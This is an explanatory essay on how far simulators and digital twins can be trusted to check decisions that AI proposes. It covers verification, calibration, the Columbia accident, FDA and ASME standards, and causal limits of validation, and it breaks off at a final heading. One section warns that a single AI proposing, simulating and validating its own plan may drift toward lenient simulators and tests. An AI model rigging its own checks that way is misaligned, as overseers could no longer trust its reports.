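# When a simulator or digital twin can be trusted to check a decision proposed by AI

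## Simulators, digital twins and the decisions they are used to check

A simulator is a computer program that predicts what a real system would do, given its starting state and the actions people take on it. Weather services, engineers, epidemiologists and hospital planners rely on simulators because experiments on the real system are slow, expensive or dangerous. AI systems now propose actions, such as a treatment, a factory schedule or a tax rule, for people to try in a simulator first, and they increasingly build the simulator as well.

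Silva-Aravena, Morales and Jayabalan (2025), in *e-Health Strategy for Surgical Prioritization*, describe an AI agent that learns by trial and error which patients a hospital should operate on next. They tested it on 1,000 synthetic patients over a simulated year in an ear, nose and throat service. The average wait was 27.2 weeks when the simulated hospital took patients in order of arrival, 21.3 weeks when it ranked them by a fixed risk score, and 12.2 weeks when it followed the agent's choices, with no extra operating rooms or staff.

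That last number is a reason to act only if five conditions hold. The program must be free of mistakes, such as letting one surgeon work in two rooms at once. The simulated patients must arrive, deteriorate and cancel roughly as the hospital's own patients do. Staff and patients must respond to the new rule as the program assumes, including patients who get four days' notice and cannot take time off work. The 15-week advantage must be large compared with the simulator's likely error. Finally, the average must measure something the hospital cares about. A manager would want to know whether it includes patients still on the list when the simulated year ended, because a rule can shorten everyone else's wait by repeatedly postponing awkward cases.

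Silva-Aravena and colleagues do not claim that these conditions hold. No clinic has used their system, and they describe their results as indicators of potential impact rather than evidence of real-world performance. *Development and clinical application of an Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System* reports that most studies of AI in surgical scheduling also stop at testing the algorithm.

### Simulators and digital twins

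Zech and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital Twins*, distinguish the model, a simplified description of how a system is structured and behaves, from the simulator, the program that runs the model forward in time. Rifi, Pehlivan and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Based Decision Support System*, describe a simulator of operating rooms that they built in partnership with a French private hospital. It takes in the surgery timetable, the details of each case and the duration of each operation. It reports staff overtime, patient waiting time and the share of each shift that the rooms are in use. Users can let the durations vary at random and add emergency arrivals.

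In a one-day example, two urgent cases arrived and the simulator replayed the day under several rules for placing them. Every rule gave the same room use (77.3%) and overtime (9.6%), because the urgent cases could only start after the last shift had ended. But one rule would have put a case in a room that had been closed for hours. Room use and overtime don't measure that difference, though staff would notice it.

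A digital twin is a simulator tied to one particular real system. The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines it as mimicking the structure, context and behavior of a natural, engineered or social system, being continually updated with data from that system, being able to make predictions, and informing decisions that have value. The committee stressed that the link runs both ways, with data flowing from the object to the model and decisions flowing back, either automatically or through a person. Zech and David use the direction of flow to distinguish a digital twin from a digital model, in which people move the data by hand, and a digital shadow, in which data pass automatically from the object to the model and nothing returns.

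Published work often uses "digital twin" more loosely than the National Academies' definition allows. The "digital twins" in the waiting-list study have no living counterparts, so under that definition they are simulated patients. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* found that only 18 of 149 studies fully met the definition. Azamfirei, Bica and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales*, looked for a hospital-wide twin acting as a command center for a live institution and found none in the literature they reviewed. The National Academies committee heard in several sessions that publicity about twins outweighs the evidence of success. A hospital should therefore place little trust in a model just because it is called a digital twin.

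A real two-way link helps keep the simulator current. If a surgeon retires or a ward closes, the twin's starting state changes too. But a twin that accurately represents today's hospital can still predict incorrectly how the hospital would react to a new rule.

### What "validated" means

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output fits recorded data. For example, a planner might alter the assumed cleaning time between operations until simulated overtime matches last year's overtime. A digital twin is recalibrated repeatedly as new data come in.

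Verification means checking that the program correctly computes the intended model. The National Academies divide it into two parts, which are whether the code implements the intended algorithms and how accurately those algorithms solve the model's equations for the quantities that matter. It requires only the program and its specification. The waiting-list study shows why verification is needed. Its priority score, as printed, subtracts a delay cost that grows with waiting time, and the agent picks patients with high scores. A patient who has waited longer therefore ranks below one who is the same in every other term of the score. This may be deliberate, or it may be an error in the article that is not in the program, but a reader who cares about the 12.2 weeks would want to check the code.

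Validation compares the model with the real system. The National Academies define it as finding how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". Uncertainty quantification, the last of the four, means estimating how far off the output could be and how much each source contributes. A confidence interval calculated from simulated results is easily mistaken for this, but it covers less. Silva-Aravena and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 11.7 to 12.6 weeks around their average. Every patient behind that interval is synthetic, so it reflects variation inside the simulation and leaves out the chance that the simulation is wrong. Azamfirei and colleagues point out that error in a model's structure is the hardest kind to quantify, because nobody can estimate it from within the model.

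The phrase "intended uses" is an important part of the definition of validation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term "context of use" for the question a simulator is meant to answer, together with the conditions and the decision at stake. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), the FDA's recommendations for companies and its own staff, says that companies often give no clear reason why a model is credible for its context of use.

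"Validated" has no definite meaning unless the simulator's use is stated, because the same simulator can be good enough for one question and useless for another. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, give the example of a forest-fire simulator that burns the right number of trees but sends the fire in the wrong direction because it gets the effect of wind on embers wrong. That simulator might be good enough for an insurer estimating total losses, but not for a fire chief deciding where to send crews. Similarly, an operating-room simulator that reproduces average overtime may be good enough for setting next year's staffing budget and still be wrong about which of two rules handles emergencies better.

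The word "validation" also covers very different amounts of work. Azamfirei and colleagues list ten activities that papers on health-care twins group together as validation, from checking the code to monitoring the system after a hospital has adopted it. Four of the ten are checking the code, checking the equations, calibrating the model, and measuring its performance on the data used to develop it. In their view, a team that has done only these four has not validated the twin for clinical use. The National Academies want checking to continue for as long as the twin is in service and to adapt whenever the object, the data or the decision changes.

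### How AI builds simulators

AI systems now produce simulators by three routes, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

Developers can build a learned simulator by having a machine-learning system find the rules from data instead of writing them by hand. Zech and David describe a port structure whose detailed physics model was too slow for live use. Engineers trained a neural network on that model's output so that it could predict the whole structure's behavior from sensor readings in real time. A learned simulator is weakest where it has little data, and if the data come from another simulator, it is also likely to inherit that simulator's mistakes.

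A language model can instead write the simulation code. Feldkamp and colleagues cite work that uses language models to rebuild simulators from the descriptions in published articles when the original code is unavailable. People can at least read this code line by line, but it may run without errors and still compute something slightly different from what the description specified.

The remaining approach uses language models to play the people in a simulation. Feldkamp and colleagues describe a well-known system in which simulated characters with a memory held conversations, formed relationships and behaved as groups. Averages can conceal errors in such simulations, because the population as a whole may look plausible while individuals flip between opposite decisions every other day.

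The FDA's guidance covers models based on physics or known mechanisms and expressly excludes models built by machine learning.

### Proposer, builder and validator

Every simulated test of a decision involves three jobs: proposing the action, building the simulator, and judging whether the simulator is good enough for that decision. In the waiting-list study, one team did all three. The team rewarded the agent for choosing vulnerable patients, then reported that these patients' share of surgery slots rose from 22.6% to 47.8%. It also rewarded the agent for treating high-risk patients, and the reported 41.9% fall in risk at surgery was calculated with the simulator's own formula, which makes risk rise as patients wait. These results show that the agent learned its task in the simulator, but they are very little evidence of what would happen to a hospital's own patients, who may deteriorate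 differently.

Suppose one language model, or three copies of it, proposes the schedule, builds the simulator and writes the validation tests. Copies share their training, so what one overlooks, the others are likely to overlook too. Say the model overlooks the extra hour staff need to clean a room after an infectious patient. The schedule will be too tight, the simulator will run it without trouble, and no test will cover cleaning. A manager would see a schedule that looks good, a successful simulation and a validation report with no failures, all based on the same unchecked assumption that cleaning takes no extra time.

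A check becomes less reliable when one system does even two of the jobs. If the system that proposes the action also builds the simulator, the simulator is likely to favor the proposal's assumptions. If the system that builds the simulator also validates it, the tests will cover the difficulties it allowed for in the code and miss the rest. Training that rewards approved proposals can make this worse, since it would also favor lenient simulators and tests. Human teams have the same weaknesses, but they can call in a reviewer who trained elsewhere, and a copy of the same model is a poor substitute for such a reviewer. AI is also taking over the jobs at different speeds. Feldkamp and colleagues regard AI help with coding as widely established, while AI methods for validating simulators remain relatively rare.

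Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) presents a rule that an AI coding agent proposed for allocating computing jobs in Google's data centers. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that the rule was evaluated in a simulator of the data centers based on historical workloads. Google then put the rule into production, where for more than a year it recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. That figure comes from running machines, so it does not depend on the simulator being right. Hospitals would take a greater risk by testing a surgical schedule this way, because a bad one can injure people rather than just waste computing time.

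### Three questions for a simulator

How much evidence a simulator needs also depends on the question. The easiest question to check is what will happen if nobody changes anything, for instance how many patients will come to the emergency department next Monday. The simulator has to reproduce the patterns of the system as it already runs, and by Monday evening the hospital can compare the forecast with the actual count. *An intelligent digital twin framework with AI-driven optimization for patient flow* (Balthasar, Marappan and Ravi, 2026) reports a neural network whose forecasts of patient arrivals account for about two thirds of the variation in their data.

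Predicting what will happen if we act is harder than forecasting what will happen under present practice. Azamfirei and colleagues warn that a model built to forecast deterioration cannot be assumed to estimate reliably what a different treatment would do. Statisticians write the forecast under present practice as P(Y), the distribution of some outcome Y, such as the waiting time. They write the prediction for an action as P(Y | do(a)), the distribution of Y when somebody intervenes to set the action to a. The two can differ because hospital records contain only the actions that staff chose, and staff had reasons for choosing them. If surgeons put their hardest cases first thing in the morning, the records will show long morning operations. A simulator fitted to those records without a measure of difficulty may then predict that moving an easy case to the morning will make it longer. More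 records of the same kind do not fix this, and there is a proof that such records alone cannot certify a digital twin.

Choosing the best action demands even more. Balthasar and colleagues propose listing the alternatives (moving staff, changing priorities, reallocating beds), running each one in the twin, and recommending the one with the shortest predicted wait. This is a concept, not a working system. Their forecasting accuracy measures how well they predict what will happen without these changes, but the recommendation depends on the twin correctly predicting the effect of every alternative, including those that no hospital has tried.

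When a simulator is used to compare options, an error that affects them all equally cancels out. A simulator that underestimates the length of every schedule by three weeks still ranks them correctly. But if it is accurate about nine schedules and underestimates the tenth by ten weeks, it may well rank the tenth first.

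## Engineering tests and official standards for simulators

Engineers who simulate heat, stress and airflow have worked for decades on how far to trust a program, and they quantify each source of error. They measure computational errors first, then compare the output with experiments. The order matters because two errors can cancel out. If a program underestimates friction and a bug also slows all the simulated motion, its output may match one experiment and be badly wrong about the next.

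### Checking the program

Engineers divide verification into code verification and solution verification. According to *Verification and Validation*, an introduction from the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN, code verification looks for programming mistakes, and solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular run when the exact answer is unknown.

Engineers can look for bugs by comparing a program's output with an exact answer, but most problems don't have a known one. In the method of manufactured solutions, the engineer chooses an answer first and then works out a problem that it solves. For example, in a rod of length 1 with both ends at temperature zero, the equation −u″(x) = s(x) links the temperature u at each point x to the heat s supplied there. The engineer picks a temperature curve, say u(x) = sin(πx), and differentiates it twice to get s(x) = π² sin(πx).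 Given that heat supply as input, a correct program must return the sine curve. The heat supply doesn't have to be physically realistic, because the test concerns only the mathematics.

A computer solves such an equation on a grid of points, so it only approximates the sine curve. A standard method has an error of 0.0083 at the middle of the rod with ten intervals and 0.0021 with twenty. Halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter, as theory predicts for this method. If halving the spacing divides the error by 2ᵖ, engineers call p the order of accuracy, so here p is 2. A mistake in the code for the ends of the rod might reduce p to 1. Both answers could still look fine on a graph, but the error would only halve, which would reveal the bug. The test checks only the code that the chosen curve exercises, so a temperature that never changes with time cannot reveal a mistake in the code that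 steps through time.

Solution verification applies the same idea to a real problem. Suppose a program computes a drag coefficient on three grids, each twice as fine as the one before, and gets 0.925, 0.961 and 0.970. The result changes by 0.036 at the first refinement and by 0.009 at the second. The ratio of the changes is 4, and since 4 = 2², the observed order is 2. If each further refinement adds a quarter of the previous change, the additions will total 0.009/(4 − 1) = 0.003. The extrapolated value is therefore 0.973, and the result on the finest grid is probably off by about 0.003.

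This estimate is reliable only if the error shrinks at the expected rate, or order, as the grid is refined. According to a chapter in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, an engineer should expect an order of 1 from some common structural methods and 2 from a second-order fluid method, provided that the flow contains no shock wave. An observed order of 0.7 where theory gives 2 means that the grids are too coarse or the code has a bug, so the extrapolated value deserves little trust. Refinement also has a limit, because rounding errors accumulate on extremely fine grids and can exceed the error that the engineer is trying to remove.

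Programmers can test a hospital simulator on simplified cases with known answers, even though it has no grid to refine. If patients arrive at random at an average of four an hour, and one clerk with randomly varying service times can serve an average of five an hour, queueing theory gives an average wait of 48 minutes under standard assumptions. A programmer can reduce the simulator to that one desk and check whether it gives the same result. This test works whether a person or a language model wrote the code. Learned simulators are harder to check because there are no written equations for the code to match. The National Academies found that methods for judging a model's fidelity are mature for some equation-based models of a single discipline, but less mature for models fitted to data and for systems that couple several kinds of physics.

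### Comparing the output with measurements

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, or ASME, publishes a standard called V&V 20 for validating simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer. Its comparison begins with E, the simulated value minus the measured one. The standard then sets E against a validation uncertainty, which combines three sources of doubt:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

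Here u_num is the numerical uncertainty from solution verification, u_input is the uncertainty from not knowing the simulator's inputs exactly, and u_D is the measurement uncertainty. The formula assumes that the three are independent.

Suppose a simulator predicts 67°C for a battery casing and a thermometer reads 60°C, so E = 7. If the three uncertainties are 2, 4 and 3 degrees, u_val is √29, or about 5.4, and the model's own error is probably between 1.6 and 12.4 degrees. An engineer who wants more confidence can double the margin. The range then runs from −3.8 to 17.8 degrees, which includes zero, so the prediction may be far too high or about right.

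Checking whether E is smaller than u_val is a poor pass-fail test for a simulator, because greater uncertainty in the measurements or inputs raises u_val and makes the test easier to pass. Our simulator fails, as 7 is more than 5.4. But suppose the laboratory replaces its thermometer with a worse one, so that u_D rises from 3 to 9. If the new reading is also 60°C, u_val rises to about 10 and the unchanged simulator passes.

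Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, explain that the procedure estimates the model error without judging whether that error meets any requirement. The requirement has to come from the decision. If the battery's designer can tolerate a model error of 15 degrees, the first comparison is reassuring, because the range ends at 12.4. With the bad thermometer the range ends at about 17, so the error could be more than the designer can tolerate. When the range is compared with a requirement in this way, noisy measurements count against the simulator, as they should.

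Some of the uncertainty in a test, such as error from a poor thermometer, applies only to that test. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, distinguish this from "traveling" uncertainties, which come with the model to every new application. Uncertainty from a wrong equation for heat loss is of this second kind. A good result in one test is therefore most informative about a new use when the same physics governs both.

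### How calibration can hide a mistake

An engineer who finds E = 7 may calibrate the simulator by adjusting its parameters until the gap disappears. That measurement can then no longer serve as a test. ASME's teaching module *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025) describes validation as using measurements that played no part in developing the model. Calibration can also do harm, because the adjusted parameter may compensate for something the simulator leaves out.

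Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan gave the standard statistical treatment in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). They write each measurement z, taken under conditions x, as

z = ρ η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

The simulator's output is η, the unknown parameters are θ, and measurement noise is ε. The factor ρ rescales the output, and many later users set it to 1. The new element was the discrepancy, δ(x), which is the amount by which the simulator would still be wrong under conditions x even with the best possible parameters. Calibrating without it means assuming that the simulator describes the world perfectly once θ is right.

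An operating room shows what can go wrong. Suppose that in the real room, staff take 25 minutes to clean between operations and the first operation of the day starts 20 minutes late. The simulator has no late starts. A planner calibrates its cleaning time on days with five operations, which have four gaps between them. The real room loses 20 + 4 × 25 = 120 minutes on such a day, so the planner sets the simulator's cleaning time to 30 minutes. The simulator now matches the total time lost on every five-operation day.

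An AI system then proposes that some rooms should do two long operations a day and others eight short ones. On two-operation days, the simulator predicts a loss of 30 minutes, but the room actually loses 45. On eight-operation days, it predicts a loss of 210 minutes, but the room loses 195. A planner who looks only at the calibration will miss both errors. Because they run in opposite directions, the simulator overstates the advantage of long operations by 30 minutes a day.

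Including δ lets the planner allow for this, but it doesn't always reveal the true cleaning time. If the records cover only five-operation days, a cleaning time of 30 minutes with no discrepancy fits exactly as well as a cleaning time of 25 minutes with a discrepancy of 20 minutes. More records of such days wouldn't separate the two explanations, but records of days with different numbers of operations would, as would timing the cleaning directly. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in *Learning about Physical Parameters* (2014) that a discrepancy term helps to recover the true parameters only when the analyst puts in realistic knowledge about the discrepancy. The term also offers little protection in unfamiliar conditions, where a new proposal may need it most, because in its usual form δ shrinks towards zero as x moves away from the data.

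### Columbia and the limits of a tested range

The ASME module defines a model's validation domain as the set of conditions under which engineers have compared the model with experiments. The best-known case of engineers relying on a simulator outside that domain involved the space shuttle Columbia.

On January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing 81.9 seconds after liftoff. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers tried to estimate the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. They used Crater, a formula that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-shielding tiles. Its inputs include the size, density and speed of the debris and the strength of the tile. Engineers had fitted it to tests with projectiles no larger than 3 cubic inches, because nobody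 believed that bigger debris could hit the shuttle.

The Board's best estimate was that the foam had 400 times the volume of the largest test projectile, or about 1,200 cubic inches. The larger of the two sizes that the engineers considered during the flight was 640 times the projectile's volume. The foam's density and its speed of about 700 feet per second were within the formula's limits, but its 6-inch diameter exceeded the 2-inch limit. One of the two tile materials in the analysis was also outside the range of the tests.

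Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction for two reasons. Crater ignored a dense lower layer that made the tiles stronger, so there was some physical basis for expecting less damage. It had also overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles, so the engineers regarded it as conservative, but nobody knew whether it would also overestimate the damage from a much larger one. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it in this case.

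The fatal damage was probably to the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material from the tiles. To assess the leading edge, the team used a similar formula that engineers had fitted to ice impacts in 1984. It predicted that impacts at more than 15 degrees would break through, and in one of the team's scenarios the foam struck at 21 degrees. The team judged that the leading edge would survive because foam is less dense than ice. Some of the engineers were uneasy about that judgment, but nobody did further analysis, and managers never received a full account of the assumptions behind it.

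Columbia broke up on re-entry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. In a test that July, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at a leading-edge panel, and it punched a hole 400 millimeters square, the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported. The Board found that Crater and NASA's other tools were inadequate for judging debris damage, according to findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

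Crater's alarm was about the tiles, so this was not simply a case of people ignoring a simulator that was right. Neither formula's results were very reliable for debris that size, whether they were alarming or reassuring. Either formula was best used as a reason to look at the wing. Engineers asked for images of it, but managers declined to get them.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

In response to the accident, NASA wrote its first agency-wide standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, published in 2008. The current edition, NASA-STD-7009B, dates from 2024. The first edition had teams rate a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the source of the input data, the simulator's performance in earlier uses, and its operators' qualifications. The Crater analysis would have deserved low ratings on the last two. The standard also requires analysts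 to warn decision-makers when they have used a simulator beyond its limits, which would have applied to the foam analysis.

No project has the resources to earn the highest rating on every factor, so NASA and other bodies scale the required evidence to the decision. ASME's V&V 40 standard, published in 2018, does this for medical devices. The FDA explained how it uses the standard in a webinar on its 2023 guidance. A company first states the question it wants to answer, such as whether a metal implant will resist fracture under the worst load it is likely to meet. It then rates the simulator's influence, which is how much the answer depends on the simulation compared with other evidence. Next, it rates how serious the consequences would be for a patient if the decision were wrong. The two ratings together give the model risk.

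The simulation's influence may be low if bench tests of real implants will accompany it, but it is high if the company has no other evidence. The consequence could range from inconvenience to death. The company then chooses how rigorous each check should be. For example, when it compares the simulator with physical samples, it could test one sample, several, or enough for a statistical analysis. A medium risk would justify testing several.

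The FDA extended the ASME approach because V&V 40 assumes that companies can validate a simulator with purpose-built bench tests. The FDA's guidance recognizes eight categories of evidence, including comparisons with animals, individual patients and whole populations. One category is good calibration results, though the FDA expects these mostly to complement validation. The agency doesn't rank the categories or set a passing level. It encourages but doesn't require companies to submit their plan for comment before doing the work. A company therefore makes the first judgment of its own simulator's risk, and an independent team might be stricter.

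By these criteria, the surgical waiting-list simulator in the previous section would need strong evidence, because it was the only support for the agent's choices and a bad choice could leave a sick patient waiting. A hospital could reduce the simulator's influence by trying the new rule in one clinic before adopting it.

Both documents remain current. The FDA lists its 2023 guidance as final, and ASME's *VVUQ Standards Portfolio Brochure* (2026) lists the standard under a new name, VVUQ 40. The guidance excludes learned models, and the FDA's rules for those are less settled.

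In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which applies V&V 40's idea of model risk to AI. One of its two hypothetical examples concerns a drug with a life-threatening side effect. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, and the company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. Model influence is high because the model's output alone determines who goes home, and the consequence of a wrong decision is high because a participant could die, so model risk is also high.

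In the other example, an AI system inspects images of vials to check that each contains the right volume of an injected drug. A mistake could again have serious consequences, but staff also measure the volume in a sample from every batch, so the FDA rates the system's influence as low and the overall risk as medium. That reasoning is sound for a fault that affects a whole batch. But a sample could easily miss a single underfilled vial, so the low rating understates the AI system's influence for that error.

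Machine-learning developers often use "validation" for the stage at which they compare trained models and adjust their settings. In its draft, the FDA calls this tuning and treats it as part of development. A company that reports good "validation" results in the machine-learning sense may therefore not have tested its finished model on new data. The draft does not apply to drug discovery, or to uses such as allocating resources when these don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

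The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described the document as a draft in June 2026. In July 2026, Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* reported that the departure of the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had left the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency had agreed in January 2026 on ten high-level principles for AI in drug development, but McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* points out that these are not formal guidance.

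No manufacturer can test a vehicle in every dangerous situation on a real road. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, therefore lets manufacturers use virtual tests as part of their evidence if they show that their simulation tools are credible. They must document what the tools can do, how accurately they reproduce physical tests, whether the data and algorithms are sound, what training users need, and whether the tools suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. They must also consider how a fault in a simulation tool could lead to a safety fault in the vehicle. The result is a set of limits within which virtual tests can count as evidence, much like a validation domain. The United Nations forum on vehicle regulations included a very similar scheme in its guidelines for national authorities, and its members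 have since worked on a binding global regulation for automated driving.

All these rules rate how thoroughly a team has checked its simulator, so a high rating doesn't mean the simulator is accurate. A team could compare its simulator with hundreds of physical samples, earn the top rating for rigor, and find that the simulator is wrong. Someone still has to judge whether the error is large enough to matter.

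### Simulators that keep changing

These procedures work best when the simulator has not changed since engineers tested it, but a digital twin may re-estimate its parameters every night. The National Academies called for research on continual validation, on validation for conditions outside the available data, and on how much of the checking a twin could do automatically while in service.

Sel, Hawkins-Daarud and colleagues (2025), in *Survey and perspective on verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification of digital twins*, find no settled answer to how often a medical twin needs revalidating. They consider twins of hearts and tumors, which combine scans, blood tests and readings from wearable sensors to predict how a patient will respond to treatment. They report that publications on such models seldom discuss formal verification and often leave out uncertainty quantification.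 A practical reason for leaving it out of whole-organ models is that estimating uncertainty requires running an already slow simulation many times.

Each update can change how uncertain the twin's predictions are. A new scan may narrow the range of plausible tumor sizes, while a noisy sensor or an error in outlining the tumor may widen it. Sel and colleagues also want teams to verify hardware changes, since a cheaper replacement sensor can alter the data that reach the model and may make the twin less accurate even if its code stays the same. The FDA's 2025 draft covers a related problem, data drift, in which the data a model receives in use come to differ from its training data.

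Frequent updates can make it impossible to validate a digital twin in the usual way, because the twin changes before anyone can test it on enough cases. Suppose a hospital needs 50 emergency cases to judge whether its twin handles emergencies well, and it sees five a week. If the twin re-estimates its parameters every week, then after ten weeks the hospital will have tested ten versions on five cases each. It can combine these results only if it is testing the updating procedure, that is, whether the versions the procedure produces are usually good enough.

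Such a test needs a record of what each version predicted before the outcome was known. Otherwise, updates hide the errors. In the operating-room example, a twin that recalibrates its cleaning time every night will always match yesterday's overtime, however badly it predicted that overtime in the morning. The hospital can also run every new version on a fixed set of old cases to check whether an update has broken something that used to work. It can monitor the parameters too. If the estimated cleaning time rises to 45 minutes while the time measured with a stopwatch is still 25, that parameter is probably compensating for some other change, and the twin's advice about cleaning staff will be wrong.

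Regulators can also approve some changes in advance. Under guidance from December 2024, the FDA lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a plan describing the updates they intend to make and how they will test each one. If the agency accepts the plan, they can make those updates without a new application. This suits a twin that re-estimates known parameters within agreed limits. It helps less when the hospital itself changes, or when staff start using the twin for a kind of decision that nobody foresaw when writing the plan.

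## Why agreement with past records cannot certify a simulator

An engineer testing a battery can choose the load and the room temperature, then repeat the test, but hospitals, health ministries and tax offices mostly have records of what people happened to do. The natural way to use such records is a history check, which runs a simulator with the recorded starting conditions and actions and compares its output with the recorded outcomes. A simulator can pass this check on unlimited data and still be wrong about what an action would do, and a correct simulator can fail it.

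### Truth and adequacy

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. By verifying a model they meant showing that it is true, which is a stricter standard than engineers use. Suppose a groundwater model predicts that the water in a well will drop by two meters, and it does. Concluding that the model is true commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since a false model could have made the same prediction. The operating-room simulator in the previous section was false in this way, because it had the wrong cleaning time but still matched every five-operation day.

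Natural systems are also never closed, so outside influences that the modeler left out can affect them, and scientists can observe only part of what happens. Oreskes and colleagues therefore argue that agreement with observations confirms a model only partially, and they see models as mainly useful as aids to thinking. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some ecologists considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and others held that a model can only be shown to be invalid.

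Taken strictly, the argument about logic applies to every scientific theory, so it gives no reason to distrust one simulator more than another. In *Model Evaluation* (2020), the philosopher Wendy Parker defends a more practical standard, judging a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists applied such a standard to CMIP6, an international collection of climate models. They gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. The engineers' phrase "intended uses" and the FDA's "context of use" express the same idea.

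This is a good answer to the claim that validation is impossible. If a groundwater model has predicted well levels to within ten centimeters for ten years, a farmer has good reason to use it to predict next year's level at the same rate of pumping, even if some of its assumptions are false. The farmer has much less reason to use it to predict what would happen if pumping doubled.

Someone still has to show that the model is adequate. In a handbook chapter also called *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) lists obstacles that include limited observations of the real system and models too opaque to inspect. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, adds that judging adequacy can break down when the people who generate data are not the ones who use it. Wallis's example comes from microbiome research, but hospitals are in a similar position. Nurses record vital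 signs to treat patients, and may leave out what someone testing a simulator would later need. When the purpose is to choose an action, the records are also limited because they cannot include what would have happened under the actions that staff didn't take.

### Interventional correctness

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, a paper they first circulated in 2023, work out what those missing outcomes mean for testing a twin. They begin by defining what a twin must get right if people are to plan with it. Let a stand for a whole sequence of actions, such as the doses a patient gets over four hours, and let X(a) stand for the readings that would really follow. The twin starts from a patient's recorded state x₀ and produces its own readings, X̂(x₀, a). It is interventionally correct if, for practically every starting state x₀ and for every sequence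 a,

distribution of X̂(x₀, a) = distribution of X(a) given X₀ = x₀

A twin can meet this standard without predicting what will happen to any one patient. If 30% of patients in a given state would die under a treatment, then 30% of the twin's runs from that state with that treatment must end in death. The twin must also be accurate for treatments that doctors rarely choose.

For each patient, the records contain the starting state X₀, the actions A that staff chose, and the readings X(A) that followed. Theorem 3 of the paper concerns any sequence a that staff did not always choose:

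Suppose each record contains an initial observation X₀, the action taken A, and the resulting outcome X(A). If actions other than a are sometimes taken, so that P(A ≠ a) > 0, then without further assumptions the distribution of these records does not determine the distribution of X(a), the outcome if action a were taken in every case.

The proof alters only outcomes that nobody saw. Suppose a hospital gives a drug to 60 of every 100 patients, and 42 of the 60 recover. If the other 40 had taken the drug, all of them might have recovered, or none, so the recovery rate with everyone treated could be anywhere from 42% to 82%. The hospital's records would be the same in every case. A twin that predicts 82% and a twin that predicts 42% cannot both be right, but no analysis of the records alone can determine which is wrong. Records from ten million more patients would not help, because they would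 only make the hospital more certain that it treats 60% of patients and that 70% of those recover.

Statisticians have long known this as the fundamental problem of causal inference, though Cornish and colleagues think it is less familiar to people who work on digital twins. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, distinguishes it from ordinary statistical uncertainty, such as a doctor faces when there are few past patients to learn from. Data from more patients would reduce the doctor's statistical uncertainty but would not supply the missing outcomes.

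### Hidden reasons for an action

The missing outcomes matter because the people who received an action often differ from those who did not, since whoever chose the action had a reason. When that reason also affects the outcome and the records omit it, statisticians call the problem unmeasured confounding.

Cornish and colleagues illustrate this problem with a digital twin of a car. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends one with worn pads into a skid. Drivers know roughly how old their pads are, and those with worn pads avoid braking hard, but the records don't include the condition of the pads. Suppose half the fleet has worn pads, and a hard stop from a given speed takes 40 meters on new pads and 60 on worn ones. If only drivers with new pads brake hard, every hard stop in the records takes 40 meters, while the true average for the whole fleet is 50. A twin that predicts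 40 meters therefore matches the records exactly, while a correct twin that predicts 50 appears to be off by 10. An AI system planning with the first twin might tell every car in the fleet to brake hard.

Recording the age of the pads would help, provided at least a few drivers with worn pads braked hard. But wet weather or worn tires could mislead the tester in the same way, and nobody can be sure of having identified every such factor.

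Medical records have the same weakness. *Digital twins*, a note on a Stanford University website, distinguishes two things called digital twins in medicine. Some model a mechanism, such as how the heart and blood vessels respond to drugs. Others use health records to find similar patients and compare those who got treatment A with those who got B. Doctors often choose between A and B for reasons that are not in the records, so the comparison can mislead. Adding clinical notes and sensor data reduces this risk but does not remove it, and papers on cancer twins often do not discuss it at all. Economists face a related problem, known as the Lucas critique, because people change their behavior when a policy changes. Some simulators written by language models have also matched past records and then failed to predict the effects of interventions.

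### When records are enough

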